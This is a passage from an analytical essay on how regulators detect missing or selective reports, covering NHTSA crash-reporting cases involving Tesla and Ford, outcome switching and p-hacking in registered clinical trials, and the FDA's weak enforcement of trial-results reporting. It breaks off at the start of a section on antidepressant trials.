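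The redactions may not have helped Tesla either. Electrek points out that they hid crashes that were mostly other drivers' fault. Tesla had argued that publication would harm it financially by letting competitors assess its progress. That might justify withholding a software version or technical detail, but it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that a car was stationary when a bus scraped it.

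NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to grant such requests for confidentiality. In June 2026 two senators asked why the agency allowed Tesla to redact all the details of its crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) described this as Tesla's regular practice for crashes involving its supervised FSD system, so releasing the robotaxi narratives may not have ended the dispute.

Redaction can hurt the regulator as well as the public. NHTSA relies on journalists, witnesses and researchers to point out mistakes in companies' accounts, and they can't compare their evidence with an account they haven't seen.

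### Ford and the notice problem

In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving, hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from a social media post, and its duty to report began only then. Ford did not file a false report and, as far as is known, did not breach the order.

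The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found in its report on the crash (HIR-26-02) that Ford had two programs collecting data wirelessly from the car. The first recorded 10 minutes of the journey but stopped about five and a half minutes before the crash. The second recorded changes in the driver's attention and made its last entry six seconds before impact. Ford used the programs to evaluate BlueCruise and had not designed them to detect crashes.

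A second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, shows how weak this arrangement can be. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford itself was supposed to report the crash to a different federal agency.

The delay mattered because the San Antonio car contained important evidence. NTSB investigators removed the driver-monitoring module, and Ford decrypted its data. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total, but the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in that time. A basic crash report would not have revealed this, but it could have prompted NHTSA to ask for the data.

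Manufacturers that detect more crashes attract more scrutiny, so the notice rule gives them a reason not to look for crashes. Consumer Reports proposed a wider duty covering any manufacturer able to monitor its cars, which would remove much of the advantage of not knowing about crashes.

It would not solve the problem completely, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Senator Markey's office says this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. If a car stops transmitting at motorway speed, though, the manufacturer could check whether it has crashed. Many of these checks would find only a lost phone connection, so NHTSA would have to decide how much extra work is reasonable.

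Federal rules require carmakers to record certain data from the air bag system, but not from driver assistance systems. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have recorded what BlueCruise detected saved nothing, perhaps because it lost power. The NTSB identified both the lack of recording requirements and manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes as safety problems, and a stricter reporting deadline would not fix either one.

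### Estimating what regulators miss

All four cases are failures that somebody eventually noticed, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed. The methods that caught them also have limits. A second source, such as Cruise's video, can reveal an omission only if the regulator obtains it and looks closely. Checking dates finds late reports but not missing ones, and the NTSB investigates only a small share of crashes.

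NHTSA could estimate the number of missing reports by comparing a company's filings with an independent list of crashes, such as police records. Suppose the police list contains 80 reportable crashes, the company has filed 60 reports, and 48 crashes appear on both lists. The company has reported 60% of the crashes known to the police. If it reports other crashes at the same rate, its 60 reports cover 60% of all reportable crashes, so the total would be about 100. The two lists together contain 92 different crashes, so about eight would be missing from both.

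This calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to appear on the other. But severe crashes are more likely to be on both, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. The police may also be unable to tell whether an automated system was on, so NHTSA would need the cars' data for a sample of the crashes the company did not report.

The result of the Tesla audit would help as well, especially if NHTSA published when Tesla had notice of each of the 123 crashes and how many more the agency found. If nearly all the missing crashes were minor, NHTSA's reliance on follow-up and outside sources would look reasonable. If they included many deaths or serious injuries, the agency would have good reason to check companies' records routinely instead of waiting for signs that reports are missing.

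## Whether registering a trial in advance stops selective reporting

NHTSA found gaps in crash reports by comparing them with videos, news stories and other outside evidence. Outsiders can find much less evidence about a clinical trial, because the researchers hold nearly all the data. Registration lets outsiders compare the reported results with the sponsor's advance plan. The best evidence suggests that early registration discourages some selective reporting, but researchers still often change their planned outcomes without saying so.

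### The multiple-outcomes problem

A trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. For each one, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a significant result on any single outcome.

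Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 10 independent outcomes. The chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A reader who sees only that result would think it had a 5% chance of arising by luck, when the chance of getting at least one such result was eight times higher. Some of these flukes would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one that favours it is lower, at 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

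A published lecture, *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, does the same calculation for four measures and gets 18.5%. Real outcomes are rarely independent, which lowers these figures, but the lecture adds that researchers can raise them by dropping outliers, combining measures or dividing participants by age or sex. Cournot wrote about this problem in 1843, in a passage that Ottaviani (2024) quotes in *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*. He considers a person who hears an experimenter's result but not how many attempts it took.

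Registering one primary outcome reduces the 10 chances to one. The researchers can still report the other nine outcomes, but readers know those were not the trial's main test. Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the registered one without saying so. Researchers may drop the registered outcome, introduce a new one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one, or change when they measure the primary outcome.

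Changing an outcome can be sensible, for instance if a better measure becomes available, and disclosure is enough to warn the reader. *Unrestricted Versus Restricted Anterior Knee Displacement During Bodyweight Squat Training*, a 2026 trial, discloses such a change. The researchers had registered three primary outcomes but kept only one, and they acknowledged making this choice at the analysis stage. They treated three unregistered measures as exploratory.

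### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

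In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome, they might have presented almost half of the 25 trials as successes, which is close to the earlier rate. Irvin told Scientific American that stating methods and measurements in advance makes it harder to report some outcomes and leave out others.

Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out some other explanations. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with an effective alternative. Researchers also had not begun publishing more of their failures, since nearly all trials of this size are published.

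Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their comparison can't establish that registration caused the fall. In their sample, the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas individual investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

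Their tables give two more reasons for caution. Ten of the 17 earlier successes used a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, while most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing deaths, so the later trials set a harder test. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many had probably enrolled patients before their researchers could register anything. A plan registered halfway through a trial can still prevent switching outcomes at the end, but the comparison is not a clean test of registering in advance.

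### Comparing papers with the registry

A more direct test is to compare each published paper with its registry entry. Since 2005, most major medical journals have required researchers to register a trial in advance if they want to publish it. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in 2008. According to NEJM Clinician, fewer than half were adequately registered. Of the 323 trials, 28% had no registration, 14% were registered only after completion, and another 12% were registered without a clear primary outcome.

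Even among the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes, according to the literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026). Mathieu and colleagues could assess the discrepancy's effect in 23 of these 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. This is the most worrying number in the study, because innocent changes shouldn't favour significant results so often.

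Later checks in other samples found similar rates. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) reports changes in 130 of 389 trials (33%). *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), which covers gastroenterology and liver disease, reports discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%), counting only major ones. The problem persisted after more than a decade of compulsory registration.

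Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to correct papers as they appeared. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, comparing each paper with a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, but still found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and wrote to the journal about each one.

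| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | 27 of 28 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | 24 of 34 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | 18 of 22 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 4 |

The 87% figure exaggerates the problem with primary outcomes, because it includes every missing secondary outcome and every outcome added without being declared. Across the five journals, papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes. Only 13 trials left out a primary outcome altogether.

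The journals' replies help explain why the problem persists. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that errors in registration were "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries". *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The *New England Journal* replied that it lacked space to report every secondary outcome, and that "any interested reader" could compare the documents.

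*Annals* had a point about planned outcomes, but Goldacre and colleagues objected only to undisclosed changes. The argument about space is weaker, because the papers added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes each. In the *New England Journal*, 19 of the 22 trials had a public protocol from before the trial that readers could check, but none of the trials in *Annals* or the *BMJ* did. Each check took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours, far more than a doctor is likely to spend on a paper.

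### Suspicious patterns in the p-values

Researchers can also look for signs of manipulation across thousands of trials at once. One form of manipulation is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses and reporting the ones that reach significance. If sponsors do this, or hide results that narrowly miss significance, p-values just below 0.05 should be noticeably more common than those just above it. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for this pattern in primary outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*.

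They did not find the narrow spike of barely significant results that other researchers had found in academic journals. The difference may partly reflect the absence of journal editors, who tend to prefer significant findings. But the results of industry-sponsored trials looked suspicious because the share that were significant rose from 45.7% in phase 2, which usually involves few patients, to 70.6% in phase 3, the larger trials on which the FDA mainly bases its decisions. Trials by universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry showed no such rise.

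An innocent explanation for a high share of significant phase 3 results is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase 2. To test this, Adda and colleagues linked phase 2 trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition and estimated how likely a company was to continue after a given result. They then calculated what share of phase 3 results would be significant if companies were only dropping weak drugs. For the 10 largest companies, the predicted share was 65% and the actual share was 68%, so dropping weak drugs explains almost all of it. For smaller companies, the predicted share was 57% and the actual share was 76% (Medical Xpress, 2020, for all figures).

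Small companies' phase 3 results also showed a jump at the 0.05 threshold, which suggests some companies withheld disappointing results. A small company may depend on a single drug and have less reputation to lose. Ottaviani told Medical Xpress that registration was "key for transparency", but this analysis couldn't test that because it didn't compare trials by when sponsors registered them.

*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) compared 3,604 trials registered by the day they started with 1,206 registered later. In the late group, primary results were 54% more common just inside the threshold for statistical significance than just outside it. The early group had no detectable jump at the threshold. The jump came mainly from trials registered long after they started, which gave researchers more opportunity to see data before registering. It was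 absent from secondary outcomes, where less money is at stake.

This is the strongest evidence that registering early makes a difference. The result held when Decker and Ottaviani allowed for other signs of careful research, such as keeping patients and investigators unaware of who received which treatment, and when they compared trials from the same sponsor. A sponsor might still register its better-run trials earlier, so the study doesn't prove that early registration caused the difference. Only 9.5% of eligible trials reported an exact p-value for a primary outcome, and these tended to be larger and better designed than the rest.

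The test also misses some kinds of outcome switching. Researchers who switch only when the planned outcome fails create a jump at 0.05, but those who always publish whichever of their 10 outcomes has the lowest p-value create no jump, even though their p-values are also too low. A smooth distribution is therefore weaker evidence against switching than against withholding or adjusting results.

Earlier research on registration was less encouraging. Decker and Ottaviani cite one study that found no sign that journals' registration requirements had reduced publication bias. They also cite Brodeur and colleagues, who found that in economics experiments registration alone made no difference, but a complete analysis plan was associated with less p-hacking. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require a complete analysis plan at registration, so a sponsor can register on time and still have plenty of choice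 in how to analyze the data.

### Registering late

The simplest way for sponsors to get around registration is to register a trial after it has started or finished. The legal grace period of 21 days is too short for them to learn much from most trials, but many sponsors take far longer to register. In the 2019 comparison of primary outcomes, 92 of 559 published trials (16%) were registered after they had finished.

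Some fields do much worse. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026), a review of 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, found that only 13 were registered before they began. Only four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched the registered one and had not been changed in the registry.

Late registration is easy to detect because the registry records the date of the first entry. A reader can compare that date with the trial's start date and, if the entry came later, treat it as a description of the trial instead of a plan.

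### Registering vague outcomes

Vaguely defined outcomes are harder to deal with. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, looked for the details needed to define an outcome, such as the measuring instrument and any cut-off for success. In a sample of 75 trials registered before they started, only 12.8% of the planned outcomes were fully defined.

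If a registered outcome is vague, the sponsor can still choose which result to report after seeing the data. Suppose a sponsor registers "pain" as its only primary outcome, then measures pain with three questionnaires on four dates. That gives 12 possible results, and if they were independent, a drug with no effect would have a 46% chance of producing at least one with p below 0.05. Pain scores from the same patients are closely related, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

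The researchers could publish the best of the 12 and truthfully say that pain was their registered outcome. The edit history can't expose this because the sponsor never recorded which of the 12 they would report. Auditors often can't count such cases. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found that 55 of 413 trials had a registered primary outcome too vague to compare with the published one.

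### Editing the entry after the data are in

A sponsor can update its registry entry at any time, and the main page shows the latest version. Researchers could therefore see their data, change the registered primary outcome and publish a paper that matches the registry.

In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) measured how often comparing a paper with only the latest registry entry would miss a change. Of 292 randomly sampled trials at German university hospitals, 161 had a primary outcome changed in some way after the trial began, and 67 had a major change, such as an outcome being dropped or added. In 41 trials (14%), the paper matched the latest entry and the change was visible only in earlier versions. Only two of the 161 papers disclosed a change.

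The newest audits suggest that comparing a paper with its latest registry entry can miss most changes. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) covers 122 drug trials. Researchers changed the primary outcome within the registry in 87 of them, but only nine had a change between the latest entry and the paper. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026), primary outcomes changed between the first and final registry entries in 49 of 57 trials.

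*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) also recorded when the edits happened. Of 54 trials, 51 had a substantive change to at least one outcome, and 26 had a major change to a primary outcome. In 31 of the 51, researchers made the edits after they finished collecting data for the primary outcome, and in 19 they made them after publication. In 46, they disclosed the changes in neither the registry nor the paper.

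The most common change was a clearer or more specific definition, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately on which changes were serious, so these figures don't mean that half of sleep researchers manipulated their results. Ying and colleagues found that the share of fully defined outcomes rose from 12.8% in the early entries to 74.5% in the latest ones. Many late edits may be researchers filling in details when they post their results. But an outsider can't distinguish an innocent clarification from a decision to name the questionnaire that gave the most favorable result without knowing what the researchers had seen when they made the edit.

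Counting registry edits can also make careful sponsors look worse, much as disengagement rates did for companies with cautious test drivers. Holst and colleagues found changes within the registry in 47% of industry trials and 14% of others, and suggested that companies might be keeping their entries more accurate. In the sleep trials, industry funding was associated with fewer major changes to primary outcomes.

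Even so, the edit history is one of the system's best features. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a dated copy of every version of an entry, and anyone can compare two versions side by side. A sponsor can revise its plan but can't erase the original, so a suspicious change remains visible years later.

### Who does the checking

Academic researchers carried out nearly all of the comparisons described here, usually by hand and after publication. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov review entries for missing information, but that review doesn't show whether a later paper matches the plan. Peer reviewers consult the registry in only a minority of cases, according to Holst and colleagues.

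Ying and colleagues note that the FDA requires prior approval for certain changes to a trial, including changes to primary outcomes, and that European rules require authorisation for substantial modifications. But none of the audits describes a regulator taking action because a published outcome differed from the registered one. Judged by what agencies did with the information, registration has so far informed researchers much more clearly than regulators.

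According to the research blog Absolutely Maybe, Isabelle Boutron described the benefit of trial registers as "collective accountability", because researchers, regulators and others can all track what happened to a planned trial. But nobody in particular has to do this. Outsiders who find a discrepancy must persuade a journal to correct it, and Goldacre's team failed to get 35 of its 58 letters published. Authors therefore risk little by not explaining a discrepancy. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 papers didn't match the registered ones at all, but only four papers gave specific reasons for a discrepancy.

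Cost is becoming a poor excuse for not checking whether a trial's registered outcomes have changed. Ying and colleagues used language models to compare early and late registry entries for 150 trials, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.80 each. The system caught 97% of changed outcomes, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. At the highest price, checking 5,000 trials would cost $9,000. People took about 27 minutes per trial to review a model's answers, so reviewing all 5,000 would take about 2,250 hours, a little more than a year's work for one person. That person would still have to judge whether each change was justified, which the system can't do.

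### Evidence that would show whether registration works

Researchers first need to know how often switching a trial's primary outcome makes the treatment look better. They could compare the result for each original outcome with the published result for its replacement. Mathieu and colleagues found that the replacement looked more favourable in 19 of the 23 cases they could assess. If that were usually true, the switching would be hard to defend. Automated comparison could identify thousands of possible switches, but researchers could test only those where the sponsor had posted results for the original outcome.

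The registry could make edits much easier to interpret by asking for one more date, the day the researchers first saw results broken down by treatment. An edit before that day couldn't be a response to the results, while an undisclosed edit after it would deserve an explanation. Holst and colleagues knew when each trial was completed but not when its researchers closed the dataset, so they couldn't separate the two kinds of edit.

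Randomly assigning trials to register or not is unrealistic, but ClinicalTrials.gov could randomly choose half of new entries for an automated check and ask those sponsors to define any vague outcome before enrolling patients. If those trials later had fewer undisclosed changes and fewer surprising successes than the others, the NIH would know that a more precise plan reduces selective reporting. If the two groups looked the same, preventing selective reporting would probably require someone with the authority to act when sponsors depart from their registered plans.

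## Whether companies obey a reporting duty when penalties are not used

The FDA can fine sponsors that fail to post their trial results, but it has apparently never done so. The requirement's long record therefore shows how companies behave when they have a legal duty but face little risk of punishment. Most sponsors post their results eventually, but well under half have done so on time.

### Late, missing and exempt trials

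On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA (2026) made the reminders public on April 13 and reported that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting requirement had no results submitted. Some of the reminders concerned results that may only have been waiting for quality control at the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, so the 3,000 trials are not the same group as the 29.6%.

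Most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov are exempt from the duty to report results. In 2023, Califf, then FDA commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that less than 15% of the almost half a million trials on the site appeared to be covered. Counts of missing results can be badly misleading if they include exempt trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, 1,468 trials that had ended more than 395 days earlier still had no results on the site. US law, as the public tracker then applied it, required results from only four of them.

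DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), made the first full count of covered trials after the 2016 rule clarified which ones had to report. They applied the rule's criteria to every trial on ClinicalTrials.gov in September 2019, leaving out 666 trials with permission to report later and any trial whose status depended on information the site keeps confidential. Long and Fox, in *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007*, used data from the same research group to cover trials whose results were due by September 2022.

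| | DeVito and colleagues, 2019 | Long and Fox, 2022 | FDA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials due | 4,209 | 13,914 | Not published |
| Reported on time | 1,722 (40.9%) | 5,774 (41.5%) | Not published |
| Reported late | 964 (22.9%) | 4,452 (32.0%) | Not published |
| Missing | 1,523 (36.2%) | 3,688 (26.5%) | 29.6% |

The missing shares in the bottom row depend heavily on how long ago the trials were due, so they don't show that reporting improved and then got slightly worse. If 41% of trials are reported on time, 59% are missing the day after the deadline, and that share falls as late results arrive. The 2022 count includes many trials that had been due for years, which gave their sponsors more time to catch up. King & Spalding point out that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined, or how many of the studies tested drugs and how many tested devices. The agency can also decide which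 trials are covered by consulting confidential files that outside researchers can't see.

The on-time share is a better guide to whether sponsors obey the deadline, because late filings can't affect it. It hardly changed between the first two counts. The FDA hasn't published an equivalent figure for 2026.

### Letters without fines

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 FDA pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. At about 18 pre-notices a year, the FDA would need well over a century to send one for each of the 3,000 trials in its March reminders.

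FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists eight formal notices, and its column for fines was still empty in July 2026. Two of the notices went to individual doctors, and none went to any of the largest drug companies. In October the agency sent two more, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). It had earlier sent Duchesnay a pre-notice about a trial of its nausea drug in pregnant adolescents. No fines since the reminders are publicly known.

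The maximum daily fine, originally $10,000, had risen with inflation to $14,724 per trial when *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* appeared. Long and Fox calculated that by March 2023 the government could have collected more than $45 billion. That total is hypothetical because daily fines begin only if a sponsor still has not complied 30 days after a formal notice, and the FDA had sent only four such notices.

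This sequence gives a sponsor little financial reason to file before the FDA contacts it. The sponsor will probably never receive a letter, and if it does, it can still file in time to avoid the daily fines. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first formal notice in April 2021, had not responded to the agency's earlier communication. According to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*, it filed the results, which were negative, within a day of the notice, so they were presumably ready or nearly ready before it arrived.

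Letters usually get the sponsors that receive them to act. Califf wrote that, by December 2023, more than 90% of the 100 or so pre-notices sent had led the recipient to address the problem, and all five formal notices had succeeded without further action. The share that filed results may be lower, because a recipient could also show that its trial was exempt. The FDA has also closed some cases without any results because the company no longer existed.

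There is much less evidence that the letters influence anyone else. Long and Fox found that 40.7% of trials reported on time before the first formal notice and 42.3% did afterwards. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it amounts to 16 more on-time reports per 1,000 trials. Their annual figures, which run slightly lower, peaked at 40.9% in 2021 and fell to 37.5% in 2022. If sponsors had taken the first notice as a serious warning, the improvement should have been larger and lasted longer.

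### What the duty achieves without fines

The timing of filings suggests that the law's one-year deadline influences sponsors even when penalties are not used. DeVito and colleagues found that filings rose steeply as the deadline approached, especially from companies. Half of all covered trials had reported within 424 days, which is 59 days past the deadline.

Reporting also improved before the FDA sent any formal notices. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and were probably subject to the reporting duty. Only 13.4% reported within a year, about a third of the rate that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019. Some of the increase is probably an artefact, because the earlier study unavoidably included trials that turned out to be exempt. But the clearer rule probably helped too,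 since sponsors can't easily meet a deadline they don't know applies to them.

The British universities offer a rough comparison with having no legal duty. Nearly 90% of the trials in that study had no results on the American site and no legal requirement to post them there. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the law, because the universities had less reason than American sponsors to use the site and some results may have been in journals. Even so, an unenforced legal duty seems to produce far more reporting than a purely ethical one.

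### Forgetting or hiding

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it sent the reminders, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and mentioned their share prices. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, accept that this may happen in a few cases, but in their experience the usual causes of non-reporting are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that researchers often don't know about the requirement, or think mainly about publishing in a journal.

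Much of the evidence suggests that sponsors miss reporting deadlines for innocent reasons rather than to hide results, although the lawyers who advise sponsors have an interest in that explanation. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting were about 17 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Large sponsors have at least as much to hide, but they also have staff dedicated to filing. US government sponsors, which have no share price to protect, had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

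In Long and Fox's figures, companies and non-industry sponsors such as universities had reported results for almost the same share of their trials, about 73%. But companies had filed 49% of theirs on time, against 36% for the others. When a company trial misses the deadline, its results are more likely to remain unreported than those of another sponsor's late trial. Some of those companies have probably gone out of business, while others may be withholding a disappointing result, and the totals don't show how many fall into each group.

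A reminder should be enough for a sponsor that forgot to report, but one that is hiding a failed trial will weigh the harm from disclosing it against the risk of a fine.

### The FDA's case for restraint

In February 2023, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, issue formal notices more readily, and fine sponsors that still refused to comply. The FDA rejected all three requests (FDA, 2024). It agreed to publish its pre-notices, and had already posted the existing ones in December 2023.

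The FDA mainly argued that enforcement takes staff time from other work, such as evaluating inspection reports. It said no software can reliably identify which trials are covered, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. Imposing a fine takes even longer because the agency must assemble evidence and witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor is entitled to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal within the health department and again in federal court.

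The FDA also argued that the problem was smaller than the petition suggested. More than 430 inspections of sponsors since 2017 had found few violations of the reporting rules. This is hard to reconcile with the outside counts unless the inspected sponsors were unusually diligent. That is quite possible, since a company that expects an inspection has good reason to comply.

The FDA's priorities are more convincing. It concentrates on unapproved products because doctors can already read the label and the FDA's review of an approved one. UAEM wanted it to start with approved products, which patients are already taking. The FDA's approach makes sense for the trials that supported approval, but less sense for later trials, whose results the original review could not have included.

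According to the reply, the FDA also lacks urgency because the posted summaries are "only a portion" of the data that companies may submit when they apply to sell a product. The agency is therefore enforcing a duty that mainly benefits others. The FDA often loses little when a trial summary is missing, whereas NHTSA may lose a lead when a crash report is missing.

In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) worried that "excessive focus on FDA compliance activities" diverts attention from what universities and companies should do themselves. All of them worked at the FDA or had recently left it.

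Critics think this relies too much on goodwill. UAEM says violations go unaddressed because oversight is limited. Till Bruckner, writing for the campaign group TranspariMED, welcomed the second formal notice in 2021 but noted warnings that patchy enforcement puts patients at risk.

The FDA's own success rate is the best argument for sending more pre-notices. If nine in ten recipients comply, each additional letter should produce a result at modest cost, and very few cases would reach a judge. The March 2026 reminders also weaken the argument about manual checking, since the agency contacted 2,200 sponsors at once. Those messages made no formal accusation, so sending a few to the wrong people would do little harm. The agency could use the replies to rule out exempt trials, then send pre-notices to sponsors that didn't answer.

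### Reminders, trackers and funders

In a randomised trial described in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, Maruani and colleagues emailed investigators who had completed trials of drugs already on sale. Six months later, 24% of those trials had posted results, compared with 14% in the control group. If the FDA's 2026 reminders worked equally well, they would produce about 300 extra sets of results from 3,000 trials. Reminders from a regulator may be more effective than emails from researchers, but the FDA does not appear to have published how many recipients have since filed results.

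Public trackers put pressure on sponsors by naming them. The website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials, ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed, and was still being updated in November 2026. DeVito and colleagues, who belong to the group that runs the site, found that the share of trials reported on time stopped improving in July 2018, so publicity alone has not been enough to make all sponsors comply in the United States.

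A similar tracker seems to have achieved more in Europe, where sponsors generally have 12 months to post results, or six for trials in children. The tracker identified research institutions that broke this rule, and campaigners used its figures to persuade policymakers to put pressure on them. The institutions could not easily ignore policymakers, and their reporting then improved rapidly.

European experience also shows that a high filing rate can make sponsors look more compliant than they are. *CTIS results in the spotlight*, by Citeline, a company that sells services to trial sponsors, describes filings in the EU's newer database in which the data were redacted. The database doesn't automatically check what a filing contains. In the United States, the National Library of Medicine reviews results before posting them, which makes it harder to pass off an empty filing as a report.

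Funders can press universities more directly than the FDA has. An inspector general's audit found in August 2022 that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied, and the NIH has since sent more than 300 letters to institutions it funds. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh singled out NIH-funded studies for improving after the new rule took effect in 2017. Long and Fox found that 97% of the trials the NIH itself sponsored had reported results, though only 45% had done so on time.

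Litigation has mainly changed which trials are covered. In *Seife v. HHS*, a federal court ruled in February 2020 that the government had wrongly excused many trials from before the 2017 rule. Sponsors must now report results from older trials if the FDA has since approved the product. The ruling increased the number of overdue trials but did not make the FDA pursue them, and the Oxford tracker had not added these trials by the time of the British study. Private lawsuits could matter more to drug companies. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* warns that patients suing over a drug's side effects may use missing results as evidence of concealment, even if the FDA never imposes a penalty.

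Sponsors comply more often when the FDA itself has asked for a study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research on studies that the agency required, or that companies agreed to, when it approved a drug. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results. The FDA knows which of these studies to expect and from whom, so it can tell that one is missing without searching a database of half a million entries.

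### Testing what a penalty would add

The FDA could help show what the March reminders achieved by publishing how many of the 3,000 trials later posted results, how many proved exempt and how many belonged to companies that had closed. Trials that became overdue shortly after March 30, and so received no reminder, would make a reasonable comparison group.

The FDA could also test whether pre-notices work, at almost no extra cost. Since it can't pursue every overdue trial at once, it could choose at random which of several equally urgent cases get a letter first. Comparing sponsors who received a letter with those who had not yet received one would show how many file because of it. Checking the same sponsors' other trials would show whether a letter improves their reporting in general or only for the trial it names.

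The effect of fines is harder to test, because a single large fine would attract attention without showing what regular enforcement does. The FDA could instead send formal notices routinely and announce that, for covered trials completed after a certain date, it will seek a fine whenever results are still missing three months after a notice. Researchers could then compare on-time reporting for trials completed just before and just after that date. A sharp increase would mean that sponsors had been taking advantage of weak enforcement. If small sponsors still filed late, they would probably need help with filing more than the threat of a fine.

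## What regulators learn from full trial data and from safety alerts

The FDA can be relaxed about missing summaries on ClinicalTrials.gov because drug companies send it far more information in confidence, including the full results of the trials behind an application and urgent reports of suspected reactions during a trial. The FDA has gained a much more accurate picture from the full results than doctors could get from journals, but it has learned very little from most of the urgent reports.

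### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

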